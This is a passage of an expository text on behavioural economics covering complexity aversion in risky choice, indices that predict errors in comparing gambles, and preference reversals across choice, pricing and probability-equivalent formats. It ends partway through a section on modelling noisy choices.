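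Their 120 subjects chose between a sure amount and the simple gamble, and between the simple gamble and the complex one. All the options had the same expected value, but the complex gamble was less risky than the simple one. Someone who dislikes risk should therefore take the sure amount and then the complex gamble, and someone who enjoys risk should take the simple gamble both times. A person who takes the sure amount and then the simple gamble has passed up the safer option in the second choice, perhaps because it looked complicated. Moffatt, Sitzia and Zizzo (2015) report in *Heterogeneity in Preferences Towards Complexity* that 36 people did this, while 19 took the simple gamble and then the complex one. If random errors were equally likely to produce either pattern, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

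But accidents can produce one pattern more often than the other. Suppose that all 120 people dislike risk and don't mind complexity, but 25% of them get the first choice wrong and 40% get the harder second choice wrong. Then 0.75 × 0.40 × 120 = 36 people will take the sure amount and then the simple gamble, and 0.25 × 0.60 × 120 = 18 will show the opposite pattern. These error rates are only an illustration, but they nearly reproduce the real result without anyone disliking complexity.

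Moffatt and his coauthors extended the experiment with 80 students at the University of East Anglia. The students made 27 choices between options worth £10.70 on average, then repeated them in a different order. The gambles had 3, 6 or 27 outcomes. Moffatt and his coauthors used a model that estimates attitudes to risk and complexity separately, and classified about 50% of the students as averse to complexity, 33% as neutral and 17% as fond of it. The aversion faded with experience, and the average student was almost neutral by the end. A stable preference should not fade over 54 choices, so at least part of the aversion probably came from unfamiliarity.

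The students who liked complexity may have seen a longer list of prizes as more ways to win. Several experimenters have found that people like a gamble more when one of its prizes is listed as two identical prizes that split the original probability. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) lists seven earlier experimental papers that report aversion to extra outcomes and at least two that report the opposite.

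The best evidence that some of the aversion is real comes from two experiments in *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations* (Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne, 2024). They compared gambles with two outcomes to gambles with seven, controlling for expected value, variance and skewness (how lopsided the payouts are). The first experiment used students in Geneva, and the second used a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. People chose the gambles with seven outcomes less often. Unbiased noise can only push choices towards 50%, so it cannot make people pick the more complex of two equally good gambles less than half the time. Oberholzer and colleagues concluded that complexity produces both noise and a real aversion.

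They suggest that people avoid complex gambles to save effort. Someone choosing between a simple and a complex gamble can avoid the work of evaluating the complex one by taking the simple one, and participants who spent a larger share of their time looking at the complex gamble were less averse to it. Decision speed, their other measure of effort, did not predict the aversion. When people had to price a gamble by itself, which makes the work harder to avoid, complexity had a smaller and less consistent effect. If effort is the reason, a recorded preference for the simple gamble reflects how the person likes to answer questions and may be poor evidence of which gamble she would rather own.

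People may also stop weighing complex gambles. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed an experiment that varied the number of outcomes. For most subjects, a model in which people draw on a set of simple rules predicted choices better than standard models with an added penalty for complexity.

### Building an index

All of these experiments assume that having more outcomes makes a gamble more complex. Enke and Shubatt instead looked for the features that cause mistakes. A researcher can't identify mistakes in an ordinary choice without knowing what the person wants, so Enke and Shubatt used questions with a right answer. They asked 1,148 people online which gamble would have the highest average payout if a computer ran it many times, i.e. which had the highest expected value. Half the participants could win $10 if they answered a randomly selected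 question correctly. Nobody received the gambles' payouts, so participants had no reason to let their taste for risk affect their answers.

The experiment had 2,220 questions, each answered by at least 20 people. A partly random procedure generated most of them, so that Enke and Shubatt's hunches would not decide which features appeared. The average error rate was 27%, and for the middle half of the questions it ranged from 14% to 38%. Enke and Shubatt then considered 46 features and used a statistical method that drops weak predictors to see which ones mattered. They also built a simpler index from a few features that are easy to interpret.

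The strongest predictor was a measure called excess dissimilarity. The paper's example has three gambles: A pays $20 with probability 0.8, B pays $21 with probability 0.7, and B′ pays $70 with probability 0.21. B and B′ both have an expected value of $14.70, which is $1.30 less than A's. Comparing two gambles means lining up their payouts from worst to best on the same hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–30 | Tickets 31–79 | Tickets 80–100 |
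|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| B | $0 | $0 | $21 | $21 |
| B′ | $0 | $0 | $0 | $70 |

A pays $20 more than B on ten of the hundred tickets, which averages $2.00 per ticket across all hundred. B pays $1 more than A on seventy tickets, which averages $0.70. The total distance between them is $2.00 + $0.70 = $2.70. Subtracting the difference in expected value, $2.00 − $0.70 = $1.30, leaves an excess dissimilarity of $1.40.

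B′ is much further from A. A pays $20 more than B′ on 59 tickets, or $11.80 averaged over all tickets, and B′ pays $50 more than A on 21 tickets, or $10.50. The distance is therefore 22.30, and the excess dissimilarity is 21.00.

In general, if one gamble's average advantage is a and the other's is b, the excess dissimilarity is

(a + b) − |a − b| = 2 × min(a, b)

This is twice the smaller advantage, so it measures how much a person gives up even if she picks the gamble with the higher expected value. It is zero when one gamble dominates the other, because the worse gamble then has no advantages.

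Enke and Shubatt turned the features into an index by regressing the error rates on them, using three quarters of the questions. The predicted error rate for a question is a constant plus each feature multiplied by its coefficient. The last two columns of the table show the coefficients applied to the example, in percentage points.

| Feature | Coefficient | A or B | A or B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.027 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
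| Excess dissimilarity, as ln(1 + x) | 0.052 | 4.6 | 16.1 |
| Neither gamble dominates | 0.068 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Average size of payouts, as ln(1 + x) | 0.036 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Number of outcomes, as ln(1 + x) | 0.045 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Share of gambles with a possible loss | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of gambles with an uncertain probability | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in expected value, in dollars | −0.032 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
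| The same difference, squared | 0.0014 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Predicted error rate** | | **24%** | **37%** |

People should therefore find A harder to compare with B′ than with B, even though A's expected value is higher by the same amount in both comparisons. Excess dissimilarity accounts for about 11 points of the increase, and the larger prize for another 2.

The number of outcomes matters less, although most earlier experimenters concentrated on it. Other things equal, the predicted error rate rises by 0.045 × (ln 8 − ln 3), or about 4 percentage points, if both gambles have seven outcomes instead of two. It rises by 7.5 points if one of the two gambles has an uncertain probability, meaning that people know only the range from which the computer will draw the chance of winning.

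To test how much their simple linear index missed, Enke and Shubatt trained a neural network to predict the error rates from the payouts, the probabilities and all their features. On questions not used to fit either one, the index explained roughly 85–95% as much of the variation in error rates as the network did. So the network found little that the index had missed, at least in questions of the kind they generated.

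### Complexity and inconsistent choices

Enke and Shubatt then calculated the index for questions that asked people which gamble they preferred. Most of these came from a 2021 dataset by Joshua Peterson and his colleagues. Enke and Shubatt used 10,423 of its questions, with about 975,000 decisions by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered 13 questions on average, and answered each question five times in a row. In almost half of the questions, the riskier gamble had the lower expected value, which is rare in laboratory experiments.

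Two of Enke and Shubatt's examples illustrate the effect. In one, people could take $25 for sure or a gamble that paid $18 with 99% probability and $33 otherwise. In the other, they could take $26 for sure or a gamble that paid $8 with 75% probability and $52 otherwise. In both, the sure payment was about $7 more than the gamble's average payout. The predicted error rate was 11% for the first choice and 24% for the second, and only 9% of people took the first gamble, while 42% took the second.

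Some of that 42% may have liked the chance of $52, so repeated answers are better evidence. Enke and Shubatt measured the share of people who gave at least one different answer when asked the same question five times. This share was 35 percentage points higher for the most complex questions (an index of 0.5 or more) than for the simplest (an index of zero). Their fitted line runs from 28% to about 64%. The correlation between the index and inconsistency was 0.56, and it hardly changed when they adjusted for the difference in expected value.

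Enke and Shubatt also compared their complexity index with the usual explanation for inconsistent choices, which is that people reverse their choices when two options are nearly equal in value. The index explained 30% of the variation in inconsistency between questions. The difference in expected value explained 2%, and the difference in value according to a fitted version of prospect theory explained 3%. This comparison probably overstates the index's advantage, because they fitted one version of prospect theory to everyone. A gamble that is clearly better for the average person may be nearly equal to the alternative for somebody who likes risk more, so closeness in value would probably have explained more than 3% if they had measured each person's values precisely.

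Enke and Shubatt also used the large dataset for a new test of complexity aversion, based on the 6,501 questions that offered a gamble or a sure payment. If people dislike complex gambles, they should choose them less often than simple ones whether the sure payment is high or low. If complexity only adds noise, they should choose complex gambles less often when the gamble is the better deal and more often when it is the worse one. Enke and Shubatt found the second pattern. People chose gambles with three or more outcomes, if anything, slightly more often than gambles with two.

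This does not rule out the aversion that Oberholzer and colleagues found, since their experiment let participants avoid a complex gamble by choosing a simple one and controlled for risk more tightly. But it suggests that noise has the larger effect. It also shows how an experimenter can accidentally make people look averse to complexity or risk. In most laboratory experiments the gamble has a higher expected value than the sure payment, so noise makes people choose the gamble less often.

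Noise also does not always push people towards an even split. In another experiment, Enke and Shubatt told 501 people that some economists (themselves, choosing by expected value) had preferred the first gamble in either 80% or 20% of the questions. People told 80% chose the first gamble 5.7 percentage points more often than people told 20%, although the questions analysed were the same for both groups. The hint had a larger effect on more complex questions, though the evidence for this was weak using the index of actual errors and stronger using a similar index of how difficult people thought the questions were. An interviewer who suggests an answer, even unintentionally, may therefore influence people most on the questions where they are least sure of their own preferences.

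### Dividing the difference in value by the distance

Enke and Shubatt found excess dissimilarity by searching through data. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, started from a theory, that comparisons are hard when people have to weigh a large advantage on one side against a large advantage on the other. They measure how easy two gambles are to compare with the ratio

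|U(A) − U(B)| / d(A, B)

The numerator is the difference in expected utility. The denominator is the distance between the gambles, calculated by lining up the payouts from worst to best, as in the ticket example, but using each payout's utility instead of its dollar amount. In terms of the two advantages a and b, the ratio is |a − b| / (a + b). It equals 1 if one gamble dominates the other and 0 if the two advantages are equal.

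For someone who values every dollar equally, the ratio is 1.30/2.70 = 0.48 for A and B, and 1.30/22.30 = 0.06 for A and B′, so the second choice is harder according to both the theory and the index. The two measures differ in how they treat the size of the stakes. Multiplying every payout by ten leaves this person's ratio unchanged, but it multiplies the excess dissimilarity by ten, which raises the predicted error rate unless the larger difference in expected value offsets it. Enke and Shubatt consider this an advantage because they find it intuitive that two gambles become more dissimilar when every payout is multiplied by the same number.

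In the October 2026 version of their paper, Shubatt and Yang apply the ratio to the Peterson dataset. When a question was repeated, people changed their answer 16% of the time for questions with the highest ratios and nearly 30% of the time for those with the lowest. The relationship held after Shubatt and Yang adjusted for differences in value. In data that Enke and Shubatt had collected separately, people also took longer over questions with low ratios and were less sure of their answers.

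Shubatt and Yang's rise from 16% to 30% looks much smaller than the 35-point rise Enke and Shubatt found in the same dataset. Most of the gap arises because Enke and Shubatt counted any change across five answers, while Shubatt and Yang compared two. If all answers are independent, a 16% chance that two answers differ implies a 37% chance of at least one change in five, and a 30% chance implies 64%. Shubatt and Yang's result is therefore a rise of roughly 27 points on Enke and Shubatt's scale.

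Shubatt and Yang found the same pattern outside gambling. Suppose one option is better than another by 7 and 4 on two features and worse by 8 on a third. It is better by 3 overall, but the distance between the options is 7 + 4 + 8 = 19, so the ratio is 3/19, or about 0.16. If it were instead better by 4 on one feature and worse by 1 on another, its overall advantage would still be 3, but the ratio would be 3/5, or 0.6. In one experiment, people chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so each question had a cheapest plan. They contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one plan was better in every respect, or nearly so, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. Choices between payments at different dates gave a similar result. Shubatt and Yang also use the theory to explain why people put inconsistent prices on gambles.

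Pricing a gamble requires a measure of a single gamble's complexity. In Enke and Shubatt's version, the spread of the payouts, measured by their variance, is again the most important feature, ahead of the number of outcomes. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, derives a similar measure from theory alone. A sure payment is the simplest gamble, so he defines the complexity of any other gamble as its average distance from the closest sure payment. An even chance of $10 or $11 is on average 50 cents away from a sure $10.50, while an even chance of nothing or $1,000 is on average $500 away from any sure payment between those amounts. Measures that use only the number of outcomes or their probabilities would treat the two gambles as equally complex.

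### Problems with the evidence

Enke and Shubatt's index predicts errors about expected value, and they assume that people misjudge their own preferences on the same questions. They argue that judging expected value and judging one's own preferences both require combining several amounts and probabilities into one judgment. They don't assume that the two tasks are equally difficult, or that people care only about averages.

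Some of their evidence supports this. In a separate experiment, people made ordinary choices and reported how sure they were that they had picked the gamble they preferred. They were less sure on questions with a higher index (a correlation of 0.49). Participants in the expected-value task also seem to have understood that their own tastes were irrelevant. When one option was a sure payment, they picked the gamble 52% of the time, without the caution people usually show when choosing for themselves.

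But the index gives the same prediction for everyone, and people with different tastes may find different questions hard. To the woman whose utility for money is the square root of the amount, A is worth a sure $12.80, B $10.29 and B′ $3.09. She prefers A to B′ much more strongly than she prefers A to B, yet the index predicts more mistakes when she compares A with B′. Shubatt and Yang's ratio, which uses her utilities, is 0.71 for A and B and 0.53 for A and B′. She should still find the second choice harder, but by much less than someone who values every dollar equally. To calculate this ratio, however, a researcher has to know her utility function, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out. This made little practical difference in the Peterson data, where ratios calculated from estimated utilities and from dollar amounts had a correlation of 0.98.

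Neither measure accounts for how the experimenter describes the gambles, either. In Tversky and Kahneman's lotteries with coloured marbles, nobody chose the worse lottery in the clear version, but most people did in the disguised one. The payouts and probabilities were the same in both versions, so the index predicts the same error rate for both, about 23% with the published coefficients. Shubatt and Yang's ratio is 1 in both versions, which is supposed to mean that the comparison is as easy as possible. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't reflect that people may recognise dominance more easily in some questions than in others.

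People in the Peterson dataset answered each question five times in succession, so they could easily remember and repeat their last answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were. They also knew the question was being repeated, so some may have switched answers on purpose, as Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did. If people do this more when they find a question difficult, part of the 35-point rise is deliberate switching. Enke and Shubatt take no position on how much. Some questions also came with feedback, which gives people another reason to change an answer. In the phone-plan and payment-date experiments, Shubatt and Yang did not repeat questions back to back, and inconsistency still rose as the ratio fell. This makes memory and deliberate switching less likely to be the whole explanation, but neither experiment used gambles.

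Peterson and his colleagues also did not collect losses, so anyone whose gamble came out negative received nothing. This can change which option is better. In another of Enke and Shubatt's examples, one option is an 80% chance of losing $30 and a 20% chance of winning $34, and the other is a 90% chance of losing $12 and a 10% chance of winning $7. With real losses, the second option is better by about $7 on average. If losses cost nothing, the first is worth $6.80 on average and the second $0.70, so a person who understood the payment rule would have good reason to choose the first, even though that choice looks like a mistake.

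In the 3,565 questions without losses, Enke and Shubatt still found that people chose the gamble with the higher expected value less reliably as complexity rose. They also report very similar results from their own experiment with 250 people and 500 new questions, in which they deducted losses from a starting budget. But that experiment did not repeat any questions, so it cannot confirm complexity's effect on inconsistency. The 35-point figure depends entirely on the Peterson data.

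The coefficients may also change, because they come from a September 2023 working paper that, according to Enke's list of publications, was still under revision for the journal *Econometrica* in 2026. The general finding is more secure than the exact numbers, because the ratio also predicts inconsistency and Shubatt and Yang did not derive it from those coefficients. The two measures are not fully independent, though, since Shubatt worked on both and both use the Peterson data.

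### Choosing questions

A researcher who used these measures to pick only easy questions would tend to learn less from the answers. Like a dominance check, a question with no excess dissimilarity shows nothing about a person's attitude to risk. Only a question in which each gamble has some advantage over the other can do that, and these opposing advantages make it complex.

The three gambles illustrate this. Suppose a person's utility for x dollars is x^α, so that she is risk averse if α is below 1 and enjoys risk if it is above 1. She is indifferent between A and B when 0.8 × 20^α = 0.7 × 21^α, which gives an α of about 2.7. Everyone with a lower α prefers A, including many people who are very fond of risk, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the easy question. For A and B′, the point of indifference is an α of about 1.07. This is close to 1, so a researcher who wants to know whether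 someone likes risk needs to ask the harder question.

The researcher can still remove unnecessary complexity by using small amounts, two outcomes, exact probabilities and no losses. This lowers the predicted error rate while keeping the choice between a more likely prize and a larger one.

The researcher can also repeat the question, but this may take many repetitions. Suppose the predicted error rates applied to a person's own preferences and each answer was independent. With an error rate of 24%, as for A and B, the majority of five answers would be right about 90% of the time. With 37%, as for A and B′, the researcher would have to ask about 25 times to be equally sure.

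## Asking for choices, prices or probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone prefers $14 for sure or a 50% chance of $30. She can ask in at least three ways.

| Format | Sample question | Answers that favour the $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | Would you rather have $14 for sure or a 50% chance of $30? | The $14 |
| Certainty equivalent | What sure amount is worth as much to you as a 50% chance of $30? | Any amount below $14 |
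| Probability equivalent | What chance of $30 is worth as much to you as $14 for sure? | Any chance above 50% |

In theory, people should rank two options the same way whether they are asked for a choice, a price or a probability. Suppose a woman's utility for money is the square root of the amount, and she can have either $14 or a 50% chance of $30. She takes the $14. She says the gamble is worth $7.50 to her, and that she would need a 68% chance of $30 to give up the $14. She ranks the $14 above the gamble in all three cases.

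Economists often find a certainty equivalent with a price list. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount, which rises down the page from, say, $0 to $30. People take the gamble in the early rows and the money in the later ones. If someone chooses the gamble over $6 but chooses $8 over the gamble, her certainty equivalent is between $6 and $8. A list for a probability equivalent keeps the sure amount fixed and raises the chance of winning the prize. The experimenter usually picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice in that row.

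Other experimenters ask people to name a price, using a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak that gives them a reason to answer honestly. A person who owns a gamble states the lowest price she would sell it for, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise, she plays the gamble. If the gamble is worth $7.50 to her but she asks for $10, she would miss out on a $9 offer that she would have preferred to take.

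Even small changes in format can change people's answers. Three groups of economists compared a choice shown by itself with the same choice in one row of a price list. Their common finding, according to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), was that people took the safer option more often when they saw the choice by itself.

### Preference reversals

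The best-known conflict between formats involves two gambles with similar expected values, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other, the long shot, with a low chance of a large prize. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between such gambles and later to price each separately. Many students chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the long shot.

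In the first and largest of Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments, 173 students named selling prices for imaginary gambles. Of these, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer gamble. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals when students named buying prices and when they played the gambles for real. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they reported the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for gambles that lost money on average.

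Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about his answers. His long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The safer gamble had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Both were worth about 385 points on average. He chose the safer gamble all three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safer gamble at 400 each time. Even his lowest price for the long shot was above 400, so random variation is unlikely to explain the conflict between his choices and his prices. He also demanded 400 points for a gamble that could win him at most 400, which suggests that he was not pricing it very carefully.

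The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that students had no reason to think hard about imaginary gambles. They paid students in one group a flat fee and each student in the other according to one randomly selected answer. All the students chose one gamble from each of six pairs and priced every gamble.

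| Payment | Chose the safer gamble | Of these, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot | Of these, priced the safer gamble higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 127 | 71 (56%) | 137 | 22 (16%) |
| Depends on answers | 99 | 69 (70%) | 174 | 22 (13%) |

Incentives did not remove the effect, and the rate of reversals among people who chose the safer gamble was higher with them.

### How much could be noise

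Unequal error rates could produce much of the lopsided pattern in the table, as they could in Sonsino and colleagues' experiment on complexity. In Grether and Plott's second group, people chose the safer gamble 36% of the time and priced it higher 18% of the time, leaving out ties. Suppose everyone actually preferred the long shot, and these were their error rates in choosing and pricing. If the errors were independent, 82% of those who chose the safer gamble would price the long shot higher, but only 18% of those who chose the long shot would price the safer gamble higher.

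Collins and James (2015) argue that format and noise together explain reversals. O'Donoghue and colleagues have since worked out how noise could affect choices and prices without any change in preferences. They assume that errors are unrelated to preferences and as likely to be too high as too low, and that preferences are spread evenly around their average. The share of people who choose the safer option can then differ from the share whose prices favour it, because one format may be noisier. But both shares should be on the same side of 50%. If most people choose the safer gamble and most also price the long shot higher, this kind of noise cannot fully explain the reversal.

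O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. In 45% of them, the two shares were on opposite sides of 50%, but only 20% conflicted with stable preferences after allowing for the limited number of participants. In 424 newer experiments, where the same people gave both kinds of answer, the figures were 23% and 12%.

This is weak evidence for stable preferences, because the test misses many real differences. In the newer experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues could also compare each person's choice with the price that person gave. Assuming also that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were usually more cautious in choices than in prices when comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. For pairs of two-outcome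 gambles, there was no consistent difference. Because the difference varies with the type of gamble, a researcher cannot convert prices into choices by subtracting a fixed amount of risk tolerance.

### The pull to the centre of a list

Shubatt and Yang suggest why people misprice gambles in a predictable direction. A person looking at a price list knows that $15 is better than $10, but may find it hard to say where a gamble belongs between them. If she had no idea, every position in the list would seem equally likely, so her best guess would be the middle. If she has some idea, her answer falls between the middle and the gamble's true value to her.

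Take a list that runs from $0 to $25, and suppose that a person's answers put 70% weight on the true value and 30% on the middle of the list, $12.50. She cares only about average payouts, so a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 to her and a 90% chance is worth $22.50. Her prices will be

0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50

0.7 × 22.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $19.50

She prices the 10% chance as if it were 22%, and the 90% chance as if it were 78%. A researcher who fits prospect theory to these prices will conclude that she exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones, though she does neither. Tversky and Kahneman's well-known estimates of probability weighting also came from choices between gambles and lists of sure amounts. In their estimates, people weight a 10% chance as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%.

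The 30% is only an illustration. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the pull depends on how hard the gamble is to compare with the amounts in the list, and they measure that difficulty with the same ratio they use for choices. A gamble that almost certainly pays $25 is easy to compare with sure amounts, so its price should be nearly right.

The same mechanism can produce preference reversals. Shubatt and Yang's example pairs a 19% chance of $23.50 with a 94% chance of $4.75, both worth about $4.47 on average. The first gamble is hard to compare with sure money. Its plausible prices run from $0 to $23.50, so the middle of the range is $11.75. The second gamble is easier to compare, and its plausible prices go no higher than $4.75.

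Now suppose the researcher instead asks what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. This question is easier for the long shot, which already resembles a small chance of $24. Plausible answers for the long shot go up to 19%, since a 19% chance of $24 is clearly better than a 19% chance of $23.50. For the safer gamble, they go up to 94%. The next table shows the results for someone who cares only about average payouts, with a 30% pull on the harder comparisons and a 10% pull on the easier ones.

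| Gamble | Price | Chance of $24 that seems as good |
|---|---|---|
| 19% chance of $23.50 | $6.65 | 18% |
| 94% chance of $4.75 | $4.26 | 27% |

Without the pull, she would have priced both gambles at $4.47 and given both a probability equivalent of about 19%. With it, she prices the long shot higher but gives the safer gamble a higher probability equivalent. If she were slightly risk averse, she would choose the safer gamble, which would agree with her probability equivalents but conflict with her prices.

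### Changing the format

Shubatt and Yang tested this prediction with 151 people online. They used three safer gambles, with chances of 90–98% of winning about $5, and three long shots, with chances of 19–23% of winning about $20. They created six more gambles by multiplying every prize by 1.6. Each person made 16 direct choices and valued all 12 gambles, giving either certainty equivalents or probability equivalents, chosen at random.

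Most people chose the safer gambles, but those who gave certainty equivalents valued the long shots more highly on average, as in the older experiments. Those who gave probability equivalents valued the safer gambles more highly on average, which agreed with the choices. The medians showed almost the same pattern. The medians matter because the errors in O'Donoghue and colleagues' model are equally likely in either direction, and such errors should not make most people choose one gamble and price the other higher.

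Shubatt and Yang also asked participants how unsure they were of their valuations. People reported 56% more uncertainty about long shots than about safer gambles when they gave certainty equivalents, but 16% less when they gave probability equivalents. The model predicts this pattern if a harder comparison produces a stronger pull. Among those who gave certainty equivalents, the reversal rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people with above-median uncertainty, but with so few participants this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

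Butler and Loomes (2007) had already found, in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, that asking for probabilities produces a different pattern. They let people express doubt about their answers and found reversals of two opposite forms, one of which they believed nobody had reported before. With certainty equivalents, people tended to choose the safer gamble but value the long shot more, and with probability equivalents they tended to do the opposite. Butler and Loomes attributed both forms to imprecise preferences. Shubatt and Yang add a formula for which valuations will be imprecise and a model of the direction in which the imprecision distorts them.

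In a second experiment, with 302 people, Shubatt and Yang tested whether a change of format could also reverse probability weighting. Some participants gave certainty equivalents for chances between 3% and 97% of winning $9, $18 or $27. Others saw sure amounts and gave the chance of winning one of these prizes that they would value equally. The certainty equivalents showed the usual pattern, in which people overvalue unlikely prizes and undervalue likely ones, while the probability equivalents showed the opposite pattern.

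The earlier calculation shows why. Someone who cares only about average winnings should say that $2.50 for sure is worth a 10% chance of $25. If she puts 30% weight on the middle of a list from 0% to 100%, she will say 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22% instead. She seems to value a 22% chance at only a tenth of the prize, as if she played down small probabilities. For a sure $22.50 she will say 78% rather than 90%, as if she exaggerated large ones. Her preferences and the weight she puts on the middle are the same as before.

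Sprenger in 2015 and Feldman and Ferraro in their 2024 paper *Certain Reversals* had already found such inconsistencies and explained them with loss aversion. In their explanation, people treat the option they are asked to value as a reference point. Someone valuing a sure $2.50 may feel that she already has it, and demand a good chance of winning before she gives it up. In its simplest form, this theory predicts that people will be more cautious with probability equivalents at every probability. Shubatt and Yang's participants were more cautious with them when the chances were low but less cautious when the chances were high, which fits the pull to the centre better.

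Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. Among 152 other participants, most preferred payments of about $10 within five months to payments of about $25 in roughly two years. But when asked what each payment was worth in cash today, they valued the later ones more highly. The conflict disappeared when they instead said how long a wait for $27.50 would make it as good as each payment. Explanations based on regret about a gamble's outcome cannot account for reversals without risk.

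### Distorted preferences or constructed ones

Many psychologists draw a more radical conclusion from preference reversals, that people often have no preference between two gambles until somebody asks. People then construct one to answer the question, and a different question leads to a different preference. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, for example, people asked for a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards to allow for the chance of losing. If they adjust too little, they overprice the long shot. A choice between two gambles has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence.

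This theory can also explain why probability equivalents favour the safer gamble, since people asked for a probability may start with the gamble's chance of winning. Both views are therefore compatible with reversals disappearing in a new format. Shubatt and Yang's evidence about uncertainty supports their view, because it links the distortion to the difficulty of the comparison. But people may also rely more on a convenient starting point when they are unsure, so this evidence doesn't decide between the two views.

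If prices are distorted reports of a stable preference, a researcher can estimate the distortion and remove it. If each question format creates its own preference, there is no underlying preference to recover, and the researcher has to justify treating one format's answers as the ones that count. Shubatt and Yang's model assumes that direct choices are noisy but lean towards the better option. This assumption fits their experimental data, but the data cannot show that the choices were closer than the prices to what people really wanted.

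The evidence counts against the strongest version of the constructed view, in which answers in different formats are largely unrelated. Using a single set of preferences and a measure of difficulty, Shubatt and Yang predicted how the answers would change. But O'Donoghue and colleagues' most powerful test usually rejected stable preferences, though this may be partly because they assumed bell curves.

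### Choosing and checking a format

Direct choice is the simplest format to understand and resembles many real decisions, so some economists regard it as the gold standard. It also avoids the influence that a list of options can have on answers. But one choice reveals very little. A woman who takes $14 over a 50% chance of $30 might value the gamble at $13 or at $2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also estimate that, if preferences are stable, choices are noisier than valuations.

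A price gives more information per question and puts different gambles on the same scale. It is least reliable for comparing a long shot with a safer gamble, because the pull affects them differently. Prices for similar gambles may still rank them correctly. In the $25 example, the person prices a 10% chance at $5.50 and a 12% chance at $5.85, so she gets the order right even though both prices are about twice what the gambles are worth to her.

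Probability equivalents are useful when the outcomes have no natural price, such as a year of good health or the traveller's trip to Bangkok. They also tend to be biased towards the middle of the scale, so a researcher should be suspicious if someone gives moderate probabilities for everything.

Researchers can check for distortion by asking a question and later reversing it. Suppose a person says that a 10% chance of $25 is worth a sure $5.50. Later, among other questions, the researcher asks her what chance of $25 is worth as much as a sure $5.50. If her preferences are consistent, she should say 10%, whatever her attitude to risk. Someone whose answers in both lists are pulled 30% of the way toward the middle will say about 30%, because $5.50 is 22% of $25 and the pull raises that further. If the first question used a 90% chance, she would answer about 70% to the second. A 50% chance would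 not reveal the pull, because her answer would already be in the middle. A single mismatch may also be noise, so the researcher should look for the same drift over several questions.

O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting choices and valuations from the same people, but warn against offering someone a choice between a gamble and the exact price she put on it and expecting her to choose each half the time. Suppose that people value a gamble at $10 on average and she says $14. Some of the difference is probably error, so her true value is likely to be between $10 and $14. She should therefore choose a sure $14 more than half the time, even if the format has no effect on her preferences.

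When only the ranking of two gambles matters, a researcher can ask for both prices and probability equivalents. Prices tend to favour the long shot, and probability equivalents tend to favour the safer gamble. If a person ranks the long shot higher in both formats, the pull to the centre is unlikely to be the reason. If the rankings conflict, a few direct choices between the two gambles will be more informative than another list.

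## Estimating preferences from noisy choices

Researchers use a person's answers to estimate a utility function. If some answers conflict, no function will match them all, so researchers also have to assume how often the person mistakenly picks the option they like less, and on which questions. Different assumptions about these errors can lead to different conclusions about what the person wants, even from the same answers.

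### Fitting a utility function

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The researcher assumes a family of utility functions and a rule for errors, then picks the function that makes the observed answers most probable.

Suppose a woman chooses ten times between a 50% chance of $30 and each of three sure amounts. The table compares two candidate utility functions, one proportional to the square root of the amount and one in which every dollar counts equally. Both use the logit rule with a precision of 10 and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $30 at 1.

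| Sure amount | Times she took it | Predicted by the square root | Predicted if every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 9 of 10 | 86% | 42% |
| $10 | 7 of 10 | 68% | 16% |
| $6 | 4 of 10 | 37% | 5% |

The square root fits well. The second candidate fits poorly at any precision, because all three amounts are below the gamble's average payout of $15. Its best fit has a precision of zero, which makes all 30 answers equivalent to coin tosses. Her answers are about 100 times as probable under the square root as under that fit.

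Her inconsistent answers help the researcher estimate her certainty equivalent. If she had always taken the $14 and the $10 and always refused the $6, the researcher would know only that it was between $6 and $10. How often she takes each amount shows roughly where in that range it lies, provided that the rule for errors is right.

### Three kinds of error

The simplest rule gives a person the same chance e of a slip on every question, with e below one half:

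P(A) = 1 − e if U(A) > U(B), and e if U(A) < U(B)

The second kind of model, usually a logit, adds noise to the difference in utility between the options, so errors are more common when that difference is small.

In the third, the person makes no errors, but her tastes vary. If her utility for x dollars is x^α, she draws a new α each time and chooses whichever option is better under it:

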